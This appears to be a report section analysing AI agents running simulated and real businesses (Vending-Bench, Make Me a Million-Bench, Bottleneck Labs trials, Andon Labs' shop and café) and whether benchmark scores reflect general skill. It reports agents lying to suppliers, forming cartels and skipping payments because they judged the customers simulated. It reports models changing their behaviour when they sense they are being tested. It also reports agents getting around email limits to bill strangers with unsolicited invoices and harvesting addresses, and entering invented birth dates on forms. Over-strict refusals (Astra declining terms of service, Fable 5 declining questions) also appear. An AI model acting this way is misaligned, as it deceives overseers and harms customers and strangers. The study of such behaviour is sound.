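Vending-Bench instructs the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. Defenders of the models argue that an agent that lies to simulated suppliers is only doing what the user asked. They say an honest person can deceive other players in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and a useful model should likewise be able to play a crooked shopkeeper. Some add that real firms bluff their suppliers every day, and that the firm using an agent should set the agent's ethical limits.

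Critics reply that the comparison with Diplomacy leaves out consent. Diplomacy players all know that deception is part of the game, whereas the vending instructions don't mention lying. The critics also think that many people would run the simulated business honestly, even if they knew that only the balance counted. This is a guess, which researchers could test by having people play in the Arena.

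The critics are right that the instructions don't force an agent to cheat, since GPT-5.5 paid its refunds and GPT-6 Astra told no lies. But the pricing experiment shows that even a mild reminder in the instructions can change what agents do, and "whatever it takes" is stronger. Some of the misconduct might disappear if the instructions told the agent to obey the law. Andon Labs didn't vary the instructions, so its transcripts can't show how much.

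A more serious objection is that an agent which lies only in simulations could mistake a real business for one and treat its customers as simulated. A real vending business would also reach the agent as emails, prices and account balances. Fable 5 reasoned in one run that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway. That was correct, but nothing in its reasoning would have kept it from skipping the payment if the customers had been real.

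Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as if the consequences might be real. Anthropic also says that exploiting a flaw in a training environment is generally acceptable, but warns that such environments can be hard to tell apart from real use. Fable 5's argument for skipping the payment failed the first standard, even though it was made inside a simulation.

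Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one artificial task outside business, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

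The result is consistent with Fable 5's excuse for skipping a payment, because the two models were responding to different information. A model that reads a sentence about measuring behaviour can infer that somebody will judge its conduct, while one that thinks the customers are imaginary can infer that nobody will suffer. A vending simulation can suggest both, so evaluation awareness could make an agent behave better or worse.

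It can also distort business decisions, as it seems to have done when Fable 5.2 suspected its suppliers and placed only small orders. 新智元 points out that the suspicion was partly justified, since the benchmark's description warns of trouble with suppliers. If an agent gives a refund while believing the complaint is a test, the refund is weak evidence of how it would treat a real customer.

In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic compared how often that model and earlier ones showed such awareness in other tests. It examined transcripts from its automated behaviour audits with tools that read a model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. Opus 5 reached that level in 32% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36% and Mythos 5.2 in 43%.

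The figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the assessment gives little idea of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. The vending results don't settle this either. Opus 5.5 was aware of being tested slightly more often than Opus 5, and it stopped forming cartels but kept lying to suppliers. If awareness had simply made the model more honest, both kinds of misconduct should have declined.

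## Businesses run with real money

The customers in the vending simulations were a demand formula, so no person lost anything when Opus 5 refused refunds. Since 2025, several companies have let agents run small businesses with real money and real customers. Most have lost money. The main exception is an office shop at Anthropic, which began badly but improved.

### An office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs stocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesalers, though the agent wasn't told this.

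The customers were Anthropic employees, who talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. After one of them pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. It lost the most money during a craze for tungsten cubes, because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also passed up an easy profit when someone offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

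Anthropic's December follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), reports much better results with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to look up a product's price and delivery time before quoting, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic. New software also showed the agent what each item in stock had cost.

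A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, so they had many of the same weaknesses.

The better results can't be credited to the newer models alone, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions over the same months, and its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. The agents were also still easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

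Outsiders tried harder to break the system. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the Wall Street Journal manipulated their machine into giving away all its stock. A later agent in another newsroom did better. Fortune (2026) reports that it rejected a forged letter of authorisation but lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once.

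By August 2025, AI agents were running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Each machine served people who already worked in the building.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In Make Me a Million-Bench, which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026, each agent had to think of a business, build a website and find buyers on the open internet. On 30 November, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours.

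In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), every business had a US bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could not contact strangers first (cold outreach). They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The rules also excluded human help, although Astra requested it 21 times.

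| Agent | Sales | Total revenue | Spending per business | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 |

The spending column adds each model's loss to its revenue and divides the sum by five. Sales and losses come from Andon Labs' results page, and revenue comes from Faisal, whose other figures agree with that page. All 15 businesses together took in $826. The $698 that 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) mentions right after the total of 12 sales was Claude's revenue alone.

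Most of Fable's revenue came from two services. Four energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, brought in $316, and two orders of same-day funeral programmes brought in $338. Its other five sales, four of them from a Christmas business called Santa Picked Up, added $44.

Astra's lack of sales was partly due to its own decisions. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Neon completed tasks that the other two passed to a person, but it promised customers things it didn't yet have and twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

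Five businesses per model are too few to support the ranking by profit. If Astra and Fable were equally prone to losses, a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time, according to a standard rank test. The evidence for Fable's lead over Neon is even weaker. One funeral business accounts for half of Fable's total loss. The difference in sales is better evidence, since four of Fable's five businesses sold something, compared with one of Neon's and none of Astra's.

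### Invoices to strangers

Cold outreach is an ordinary way to find a first customer, so the ban on it made the task harder. A trial without such a ban, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), went badly for the people the agents contacted. Each of the seven agents received $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account and an email address. The agents were told to start at once and make as much money as they could, and they had 72 hours.

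The agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing. Across all seven businesses, Bottleneck Labs counted 11 genuine visitors.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 caused most of the damage. It set up a service that audited public software projects, wrote some free reports and emailed them to the projects' owners. When its email provider limited how much it could send, it bought a subscription to a second provider, which soon blocked it. The agent noticed that the payment company Stripe emails every invoice directly to the customer, so it used Stripe to send 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, to people who had ordered nothing. It considered whether this was too aggressive, but decided that a free report made the invoice a legitimate follow-up.

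These invoices came to $12,350. Grok 4.5 hit a similar limit, got around it the same way and billed strangers for another $81. It had already collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from the forum Hacker News to sell them a service for rewriting CVs. One job seeker complained publicly of getting about three emails a day.

Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices. If a recipient had paid by mistake, the money would have counted towards the agent's result just like income from an honest sale. The score did not account for the recipients, just as the score in the delivery example did not account for the lorries beside the school.

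This account comes from the small company itself, which ran each model once and chose which episodes to highlight. But it has published the full logs, and the complaint on Hacker News is public, so readers can check the main claims.

### When doing nothing wins

In Make Me a Million-Bench, an agent that left its money in the bank would have taken first place with zero profit, because the winner, Astra, lost $89 per business. Andon Labs, as quoted by Faisal, said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". According to 新智元, the company added that Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

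Over 77 hours, the score came close to measuring how little an agent had spent. For each of the three models, the business with the smallest loss had no sales. The funeral business had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses and also the biggest loss.

All 12 sales came through Google's advertising, where the seller pays for each click. Such an advert pays for itself only if

p · m > k

Here p is the share of clicks that lead to a purchase, m is what the seller keeps from a sale, and k is the price of a click. Faisal reports that Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, which implies about 650 clicks for its 11 sales. The average sale brought in $63, so a click was worth about $1.08. Fable's total spending was about $2.64 per click.

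Faisal says a typical rate for businesses run by people is about 4%. At that rate, a click would have been worth $2.54 to Fable. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, Fable would have lost about $14 per business, which is much better than Astra's result but still worse than an empty website's.

The benchmark is supposed to show whether agents can build a business, but three days of profit can't show whether an agent stopped for good reasons or never tried. The ranking is correct for an owner who only wants to keep the money. An agent shouldn't spend money just to look busy, and closing a hopeless business early is a real skill.

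A longer trial would help if early spending brings later income. Suppose an agent spends $250 in its first three days and then earns $10 a day without further advertising.

| Day | The active agent's profit | The idle agent's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −$250 | $0 |
| 28 | $0 | $0 |
| 90 | $620 | $0 |

Some of Fable's businesses might have followed this path. Its permit service lost $134 and charged about $79 per report, so two repeat orders from builders could have made it profitable. Funeral programmes are less likely to bring repeat orders. If customers never return and each one costs more to find than they spend, a longer trial only increases the active agent's loss.

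Changing the score instead of the period creates other problems. Ranking by revenue would put Fable first, but an agent could then raise its score by selling $10 vouchers for $5 or by buying from itself. Grok paid itself $5 in Bottleneck Labs' trial, and the company had to exclude the payment by hand. Counting every loss as zero would remove the penalty for trying, but it would encourage an agent to gamble with the whole $1,000. It would also have left all 15 businesses in this trial tied.

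The best option is probably to keep profit as the score, run the trial for several months and rank only businesses with some minimum number of unrelated paying customers. Even with a minimum of one, only five of the 15 would have qualified. The results should also include the score for doing nothing, so readers can see whether any agent beat it.

### A store and a café

Two of Andon Labs' other businesses have run for months. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes a San Francisco store that the company opened in April 2026, giving a Claude-based agent called Luna authority over stock, prices, opening hours, suppliers and hiring. Slashdot quotes a report by the local news site SFGate, which visited five months later. Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model. The reporter found an odd mix of games, paperbacks and soap dispensers,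 and no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon.

Luna's record as an employer is mixed. It dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had to be reminded of its own policy. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he was almost running the store himself while the AI kept a checklist. He still called Luna a decent manager because it was flexible when staff needed time off.

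The Stockholm café opened in mid-April under Mona, an agent that ran on Google's Gemini. Mona did well at the paperwork, arranging electricity and internet, obtaining a permit for outdoor seating, advertising for staff and hiring two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports sales of 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in the first two weeks. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

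Mona did worse at daily operations. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and it emailed city regulators in the names of two employees. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Andon Labs' Hanna Petersson blamed the limited context window, because Mona had no access to an order once the record of it had dropped out. By mid-May the café had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, though some of that paid for setup.

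Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. The café still wasn't profitable in November. It had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and the model's running costs matched or exceeded revenue on many days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). The café had taken in over $300 a day in its first two weeks, so many of the early customers may have come out of curiosity.

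After five to seven months, then, both agents had less money than if they had never opened. (Never opening is the fair comparison because an idle agent would still owe rent on its lease.) It's hard to say how much of this is the agents' fault. Andon Labs chose the premises and the type of business, and many shops run by people lose money in their first year. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear reason for the store to exist except as marketing for Andon Labs. If so, an amusing failure could be worth more to the company than a small profit.

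### Finding customers

GPT-5.6 Sol did very well in the simulated shops of *E-Commerce Bench*, but in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial it sent 20 messages offering to repair companies' web pages and got no reply. In an earlier Bottleneck Labs trial, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours. It made several sound changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing.

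Simulated shops are given customers, but a real start-up has to find its own and persuade them to enter a card number on a website that is only days old. That trust takes time to build and can disappear quickly, as it did for Grok when job seekers began to warn one another. Buying at low prices, which Vending-Bench 2 rewards heavily, matters much less to a business that sells reports or funeral programmes and carries no stock.

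Rankings also change between simulated and real businesses. GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench 2, but its successor sold nothing in Make Me a Million-Bench. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in the simulation but spent the most and sold the most with real customers. This fits the idea that its suspicion that it was being tested had held it back in the simulation, but it isn't strong support because the two tasks differ in almost everything else.

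Real trials also include the cost of running the models, which a simulated balance can leave out. Bottleneck Labs' agents spent about $360 of their money, while running the models cost about $2,800. Make Me a Million-Bench doesn't count computing costs, so its true losses were larger than published.

Researchers can't rerun a week at a real business with the same shoppers, as they could in a simulation. According to ZenML, Andon Labs is trying to combine the two approaches with what it calls digital clones. These simulations start from the current state of a real business, so researchers can run the same situation many times.

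None of the trials had a human comparison group. The 4% conversion rate comes from established ways of doing business, not from people who had three days, $1,000 and a ban on cold outreach. Adding a human group would be cheap, since the 15 agent businesses lost only $2,742 in total before computing costs. Many people in it might well lose money too.

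## Whether these scores measure more than coding skill

Skill at writing code might be closely related to skill at running a shop, or the two might be largely separate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers work on each ability in turn.

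If business and optimisation tasks depend on the same underlying ability as coding, an agent's balance in a vending-machine benchmark adds little to what researchers already know from a coding test. If those tasks also require skills that coding tests miss, a model that codes well could still run a business badly. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, so it is hard to tell from them which is true.

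### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small difference seems to support the view that a shared general ability underlies the scores.

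Epoch AI points out that release dates could explain much of this agreement, because newer models tend to do better at everything. Suppose two models come out each year for three years, and each new pair beats all earlier models at both coding and shopkeeping. Even if the model that is better at coding in each pair is worse at shopkeeping, the rank correlation across all six models is 0.83.

Epoch AI also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first sum accounts for about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, which means that scores tend to rise together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the same tendency across 39 models and 14 benchmarks.

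The second sum is weaker and only borderline significant. It separates models that do well at office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio from models that do well at video and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored highest on it, so it is called "Claudiness". Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic had focused on agents that write code and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics.

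Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far a single number per model can go. They fitted one formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the same formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a difficulty of 145.4 and an α of 0.08, so GPT-5 should score about 59% on it.

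On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. This is impressive for one number per model, although Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to those same results. The remaining errors also had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

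A single coding test is a poor substitute for the combined capability estimates. Ho and colleagues used those estimates to predict METR's time horizons for held-out models, and the predictions explained 85% of the variation. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified alone were less accurate than always guessing the average.

### The missing objective-scored tasks

These analyses mostly leave out business and optimisation tasks, so they provide little evidence about them. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 sources for the index, including GSO and PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents improve a small language model. The list does not include AlgoTune, *ALE-Bench* or Vending-Bench 2, although Epoch AI publishes results for the last two elsewhere on its site.

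One likely reason is that the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. GSO fits because it reports the share of tasks solved, but a bank balance has no upper limit. Dividing each balance by the estimated $63,000 for a good strategy would put it on the right scale, but every result would then depend on that estimate.

GSO scores rise and fall with scores on the other benchmarks. GSO's weight in the first sum is 0.22, almost the same as SWE-bench Verified's 0.23. But GSO is a test of software engineering, so its agreement with coding tests doesn't show whether an agent that codes well can also bargain with a wholesaler.

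### Coding scores beside vending balances

A direct comparison needs models with both a coding score and a score on an economic objective. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives results for a test in which agents connect software systems and diagnose faults. The table compares four models' scores on that test with their standing on Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 aren't in the leaderboard's top ten, so their balances should be below the tenth-place balance of $7,343. The table assumes that Fable 5 finished ahead of Opus 4.8.

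| Model | APEX-SWE | Rank | Vending-Bench 2 | Rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.5% | 1 | below $7,343 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3% | 2 | below $7,343 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.3% | 3 | $10,937 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 4 | $7,524 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

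The squared differences add up to 16, and n(n² − 1) is 4 × 15 = 60, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 16)/60 = −0.6. The models that were better at coding tended to earn less. If Opus 4.8 finished ahead of Fable 5, the sum is 18 and ρ is −0.8.

All four models date from the first half of 2026, so differences in release date can't produce a strong positive correlation here. But four models are too few to prove much. They can be ranked in 24 orders, and five of those give a correlation of −0.6 or lower, so chance alone would produce a correlation that low 21% of the time.

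The coding ranks are uncertain too. Mercor's margins of error are more than six percentage points either way, and only 4.5 points separate the last three models. If their true order were Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, a change well within those margins, the correlation would be +0.4 and the finding would be reversed.

The fishing problem from *ALE-Bench* offers even less evidence. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5 both there and on Vending-Bench 2, but with only two models to compare, the rankings could easily match by chance.

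### The case of Fable

Fable 5 is the clearest example of a model whose coding and business results diverge. In June 2026, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) ranked the model first on every coding benchmark for which it had a result. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 20 points on APEX-SWE, but Mercor found that it led by only 2.5 points on APEX-Agents, which covers law, investment banking and consulting. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat both models on APEX-Agents. Most of Fable 5's advantage in programming evidently didn't carry over to other professional work, as the contingent view would predict.

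Its low vending balance is weaker evidence for that view. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the same model turned 100,000 yuan into an average of 805,000, which it could hardly have done without some business skill. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5, sets a new standard in coding and finance, yet Fable 5.2 placed 12th on Vending-Bench 2. That rank may also understate its business skill, because the model suspected it was being tested.

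Coding tests also give conflicting results. In *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) reports middling results for the model on 200 tasks that involved repairing security flaws. Its code worked in 59.8% of cases and fixed the security problem in 19.0%. Fifteen runs exceeded the 40-minute limit, probably because the model reasoned for so long, though Compagna reports that four of them still produced working code. If the other eleven had too, the share of working code would have risen by only 5.5 percentage points, so the time limit explains at most part of the weak result.

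A high rank in any of these tests also shows only how a model compares with other models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score highest on Epoch AI's index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

### A harness that improved beyond its own tasks

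Another way to find out whether skills carry over is to improve an agent on one set of tasks and test it on others. Srikanth and colleagues did this in the September 2026 study whose falling hacking rate came up earlier. They kept the model fixed and let a second agent rewrite the harness around it, which they call AIDE. Each round had three steps:

1. The second agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, read the best harness so far and the results of earlier attempts, and proposed a rewrite.
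2. The rewritten harness, running Gemini 3 Flash, worked on a set of selection tasks within a fixed budget in dollars.
3. The researchers' software graded its solutions on hidden data and kept the rewrite only if the average grade beat the previous best.

The selection tasks covered machine learning, contest-style optimisation and improvements to the software around other agents. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the hidden grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The harness built by Weco's engineers scored 0.749. The hidden data mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the best harness on the scores the agent could see. Two repeat runs also found improvements, but one kept only two rewrites and the other only four.

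Srikanth and colleagues then tested the harnesses on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. They used ten problems from ALE-Bench, 22 Kaggle contests from MLE-bench, one task based on the weather-forecasting benchmark WeatherBench 2, and the 18 tasks of FML-Bench, which asks agents to improve machine-learning research code.

| Benchmark | Measure | Original harness | After the rewrites | Engineers' harness |
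|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ALE-Bench* | Contest performance | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-bench | Percentile, from 0 to 1 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | Average improvement, % | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Gain in forecast skill | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The margins are standard errors, which measure how uncertain each average is. The final harness gained 254 points over the original on ALE-Bench, 4.4 percentile points on MLE-bench and about a third on FML-Bench. These gains are 3.4 to 7.4 times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to luck. The score on WeatherBench 2 tripled.

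The final harness clearly beat the engineers' harness on ALE-Bench. It probably did better on the weather task too, though each harness had only three runs there. Its leads on MLE-bench and FML-Bench are about as large as their standard errors or smaller, so those two results are ties.

The weather task is the most interesting because nothing like it appeared in the selection. The agent received the dynamical core of a forecasting model, the part that calculates how the air moves, and had to make its forecasts more accurate. The evaluator compared forecasts for 1 to 15 days ahead with a reconstruction of past weather, using four quantities, including temperature near the ground and air pressure at sea level. It calculated skill relative to a forecast of unchanged weather. The table shows how much skill the agent added to the unmodified core, not a position on WeatherBench 2's leaderboard.

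In all three runs, the final harness and an earlier one from the same eight days arrived at the same family of changes to the core's numerical methods. The original harness and the engineers' version found a comparable solution in at most one run, which is why their margins are so wide.

Several changes could explain the gains. The original harness always built on the best solution so far, while the rewritten one kept developing solutions in five styles, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and chose between them according to their results. Every five steps, it also continued the best solution in a different style. It also replaced the full history in each prompt with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times smaller on *ALE-Bench* and let the agent try more solutions for the same money.

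The study doesn't show that self-improvement accelerates. When the researchers used an improved harness to propose rewrites, three runs had an average final grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the engineers' harness.

These results are good evidence that a better search method helps with many kinds of optimisation, including an unfamiliar scientific one. They are much weaker evidence on whether business draws on separate skills, because in all four benchmarks the agent edits code and receives a number, even when the code is about weather. A similar study that finished with *MerchantBench* or a real shop would be much more informative.

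### Harness, effort and tokens

The AIDE study also shows that explaining a score by the model alone can be misleading. With $20 per run on *ALE-Bench*, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, while Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original one. The gap is 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance, but from the model names alone, a reader would probably have expected Fable 5 to score much higher. The choice of harness matters less on MLE-bench, where Fable 5 scored about the same in both.

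Raising the budget from $5 to $20 and the time limit from 12 hours to 36 added 68 points to Gemini 3 Flash's result in the final harness, compared with the 254 points that the harness rewrites had added at the lower budget.

Score differences on leaderboards often have several of these causes at once. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional work, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra scores 42.6%, a difference of one task out of 122. Opus ran in Claude Code at maximum reasoning effort and wrote 21.5 million tokens, while Astra ran in Codex and wrote 5.1 million. With partial credit, Astra leads by 73.1% to 71.6%.

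More reasoning can raise a model's rank. According to O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, Fable 5.2 needed almost four times the median number of tokens to lead a general index of model ability, and took 45 minutes per task. But Opus 4.8 did worse in the vending simulation at its highest effort setting. Andon Labs reports that a simulated year cost $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, yet Sol earned 93% as much as Astra.

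Safety rules can also change a score. Fable 5 declined some questions, and Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer them instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting those refusals as failures lowers Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from 2nd to 94th. This drop reflects limits on which questions the model may answer rather than how much science it knows. Fable 5's average over the whole suite barely changes.

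### Whether a lead exceeds its noise

Two models with the same harness, effort and budget could still score differently by chance. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found substantial measurement noise in the combined scores. Vending-Bench 2 averages only five runs per model, so its scores could also be very noisy.

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 there by $4,333. Their margins are $1,074 and $2,094, but the leaderboard doesn't define them. They could be standard errors or standard deviations, which describe how much single runs vary. If they are standard errors, the noise in the gap is

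√(1,074² + 2,094²) = $2,353

If they are standard deviations, the noise should be divided by √5 because each average comes from five runs, which gives $1,052. With so few runs, a gap should be about 2.4 times its noise before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Gap | Amount | Ratio to noise if margins are standard errors | Ratio if they are standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5 | $4,333 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
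| Claude Opus 5 over Claude Opus 4.7 | $245 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The leaderboard therefore lacks the definition needed to tell whether first place is secure. Second and third place are tied whichever definition applies. Even under the more favourable one, and assuming the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is real, Andon Labs would need nearly 400 runs of each model to separate them. At $476 a run, the price for Opus 5.5, that would cost about $180,000 per model.

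### Training on similar tasks

Running a benchmark more times can't rule out that a model has trained on similar tasks. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in training environments for particular industries. A model trained in simulated shops could do well on Vending-Bench 2 without becoming much better at running a real shop. Andon Labs recorded a balance of $35 for Grok 4.3 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. General improvement or practice on similar simulations could have produced this increase, and the balances alone aren't enough to tell which.

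Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they can't have seen in training, then checking whether the results follow the general ranking. But outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't easily tell what counts as unusual for it.

In the meantime, researchers could learn something from existing benchmarks. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI recalculates each model's capability from software-engineering tests alone. If the result is higher than the model's score on the general index, the model is better at coding than its other scores suggest. Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity, which the general index hardly covers.

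A business version could combine the vending and shop simulations in the same way. It would be good evidence for the contingent view if models of similar age ranked in roughly the same order across those simulations but in a different order on coding. Currently, the models' rankings differ too much between the simulations to define a common business skill.
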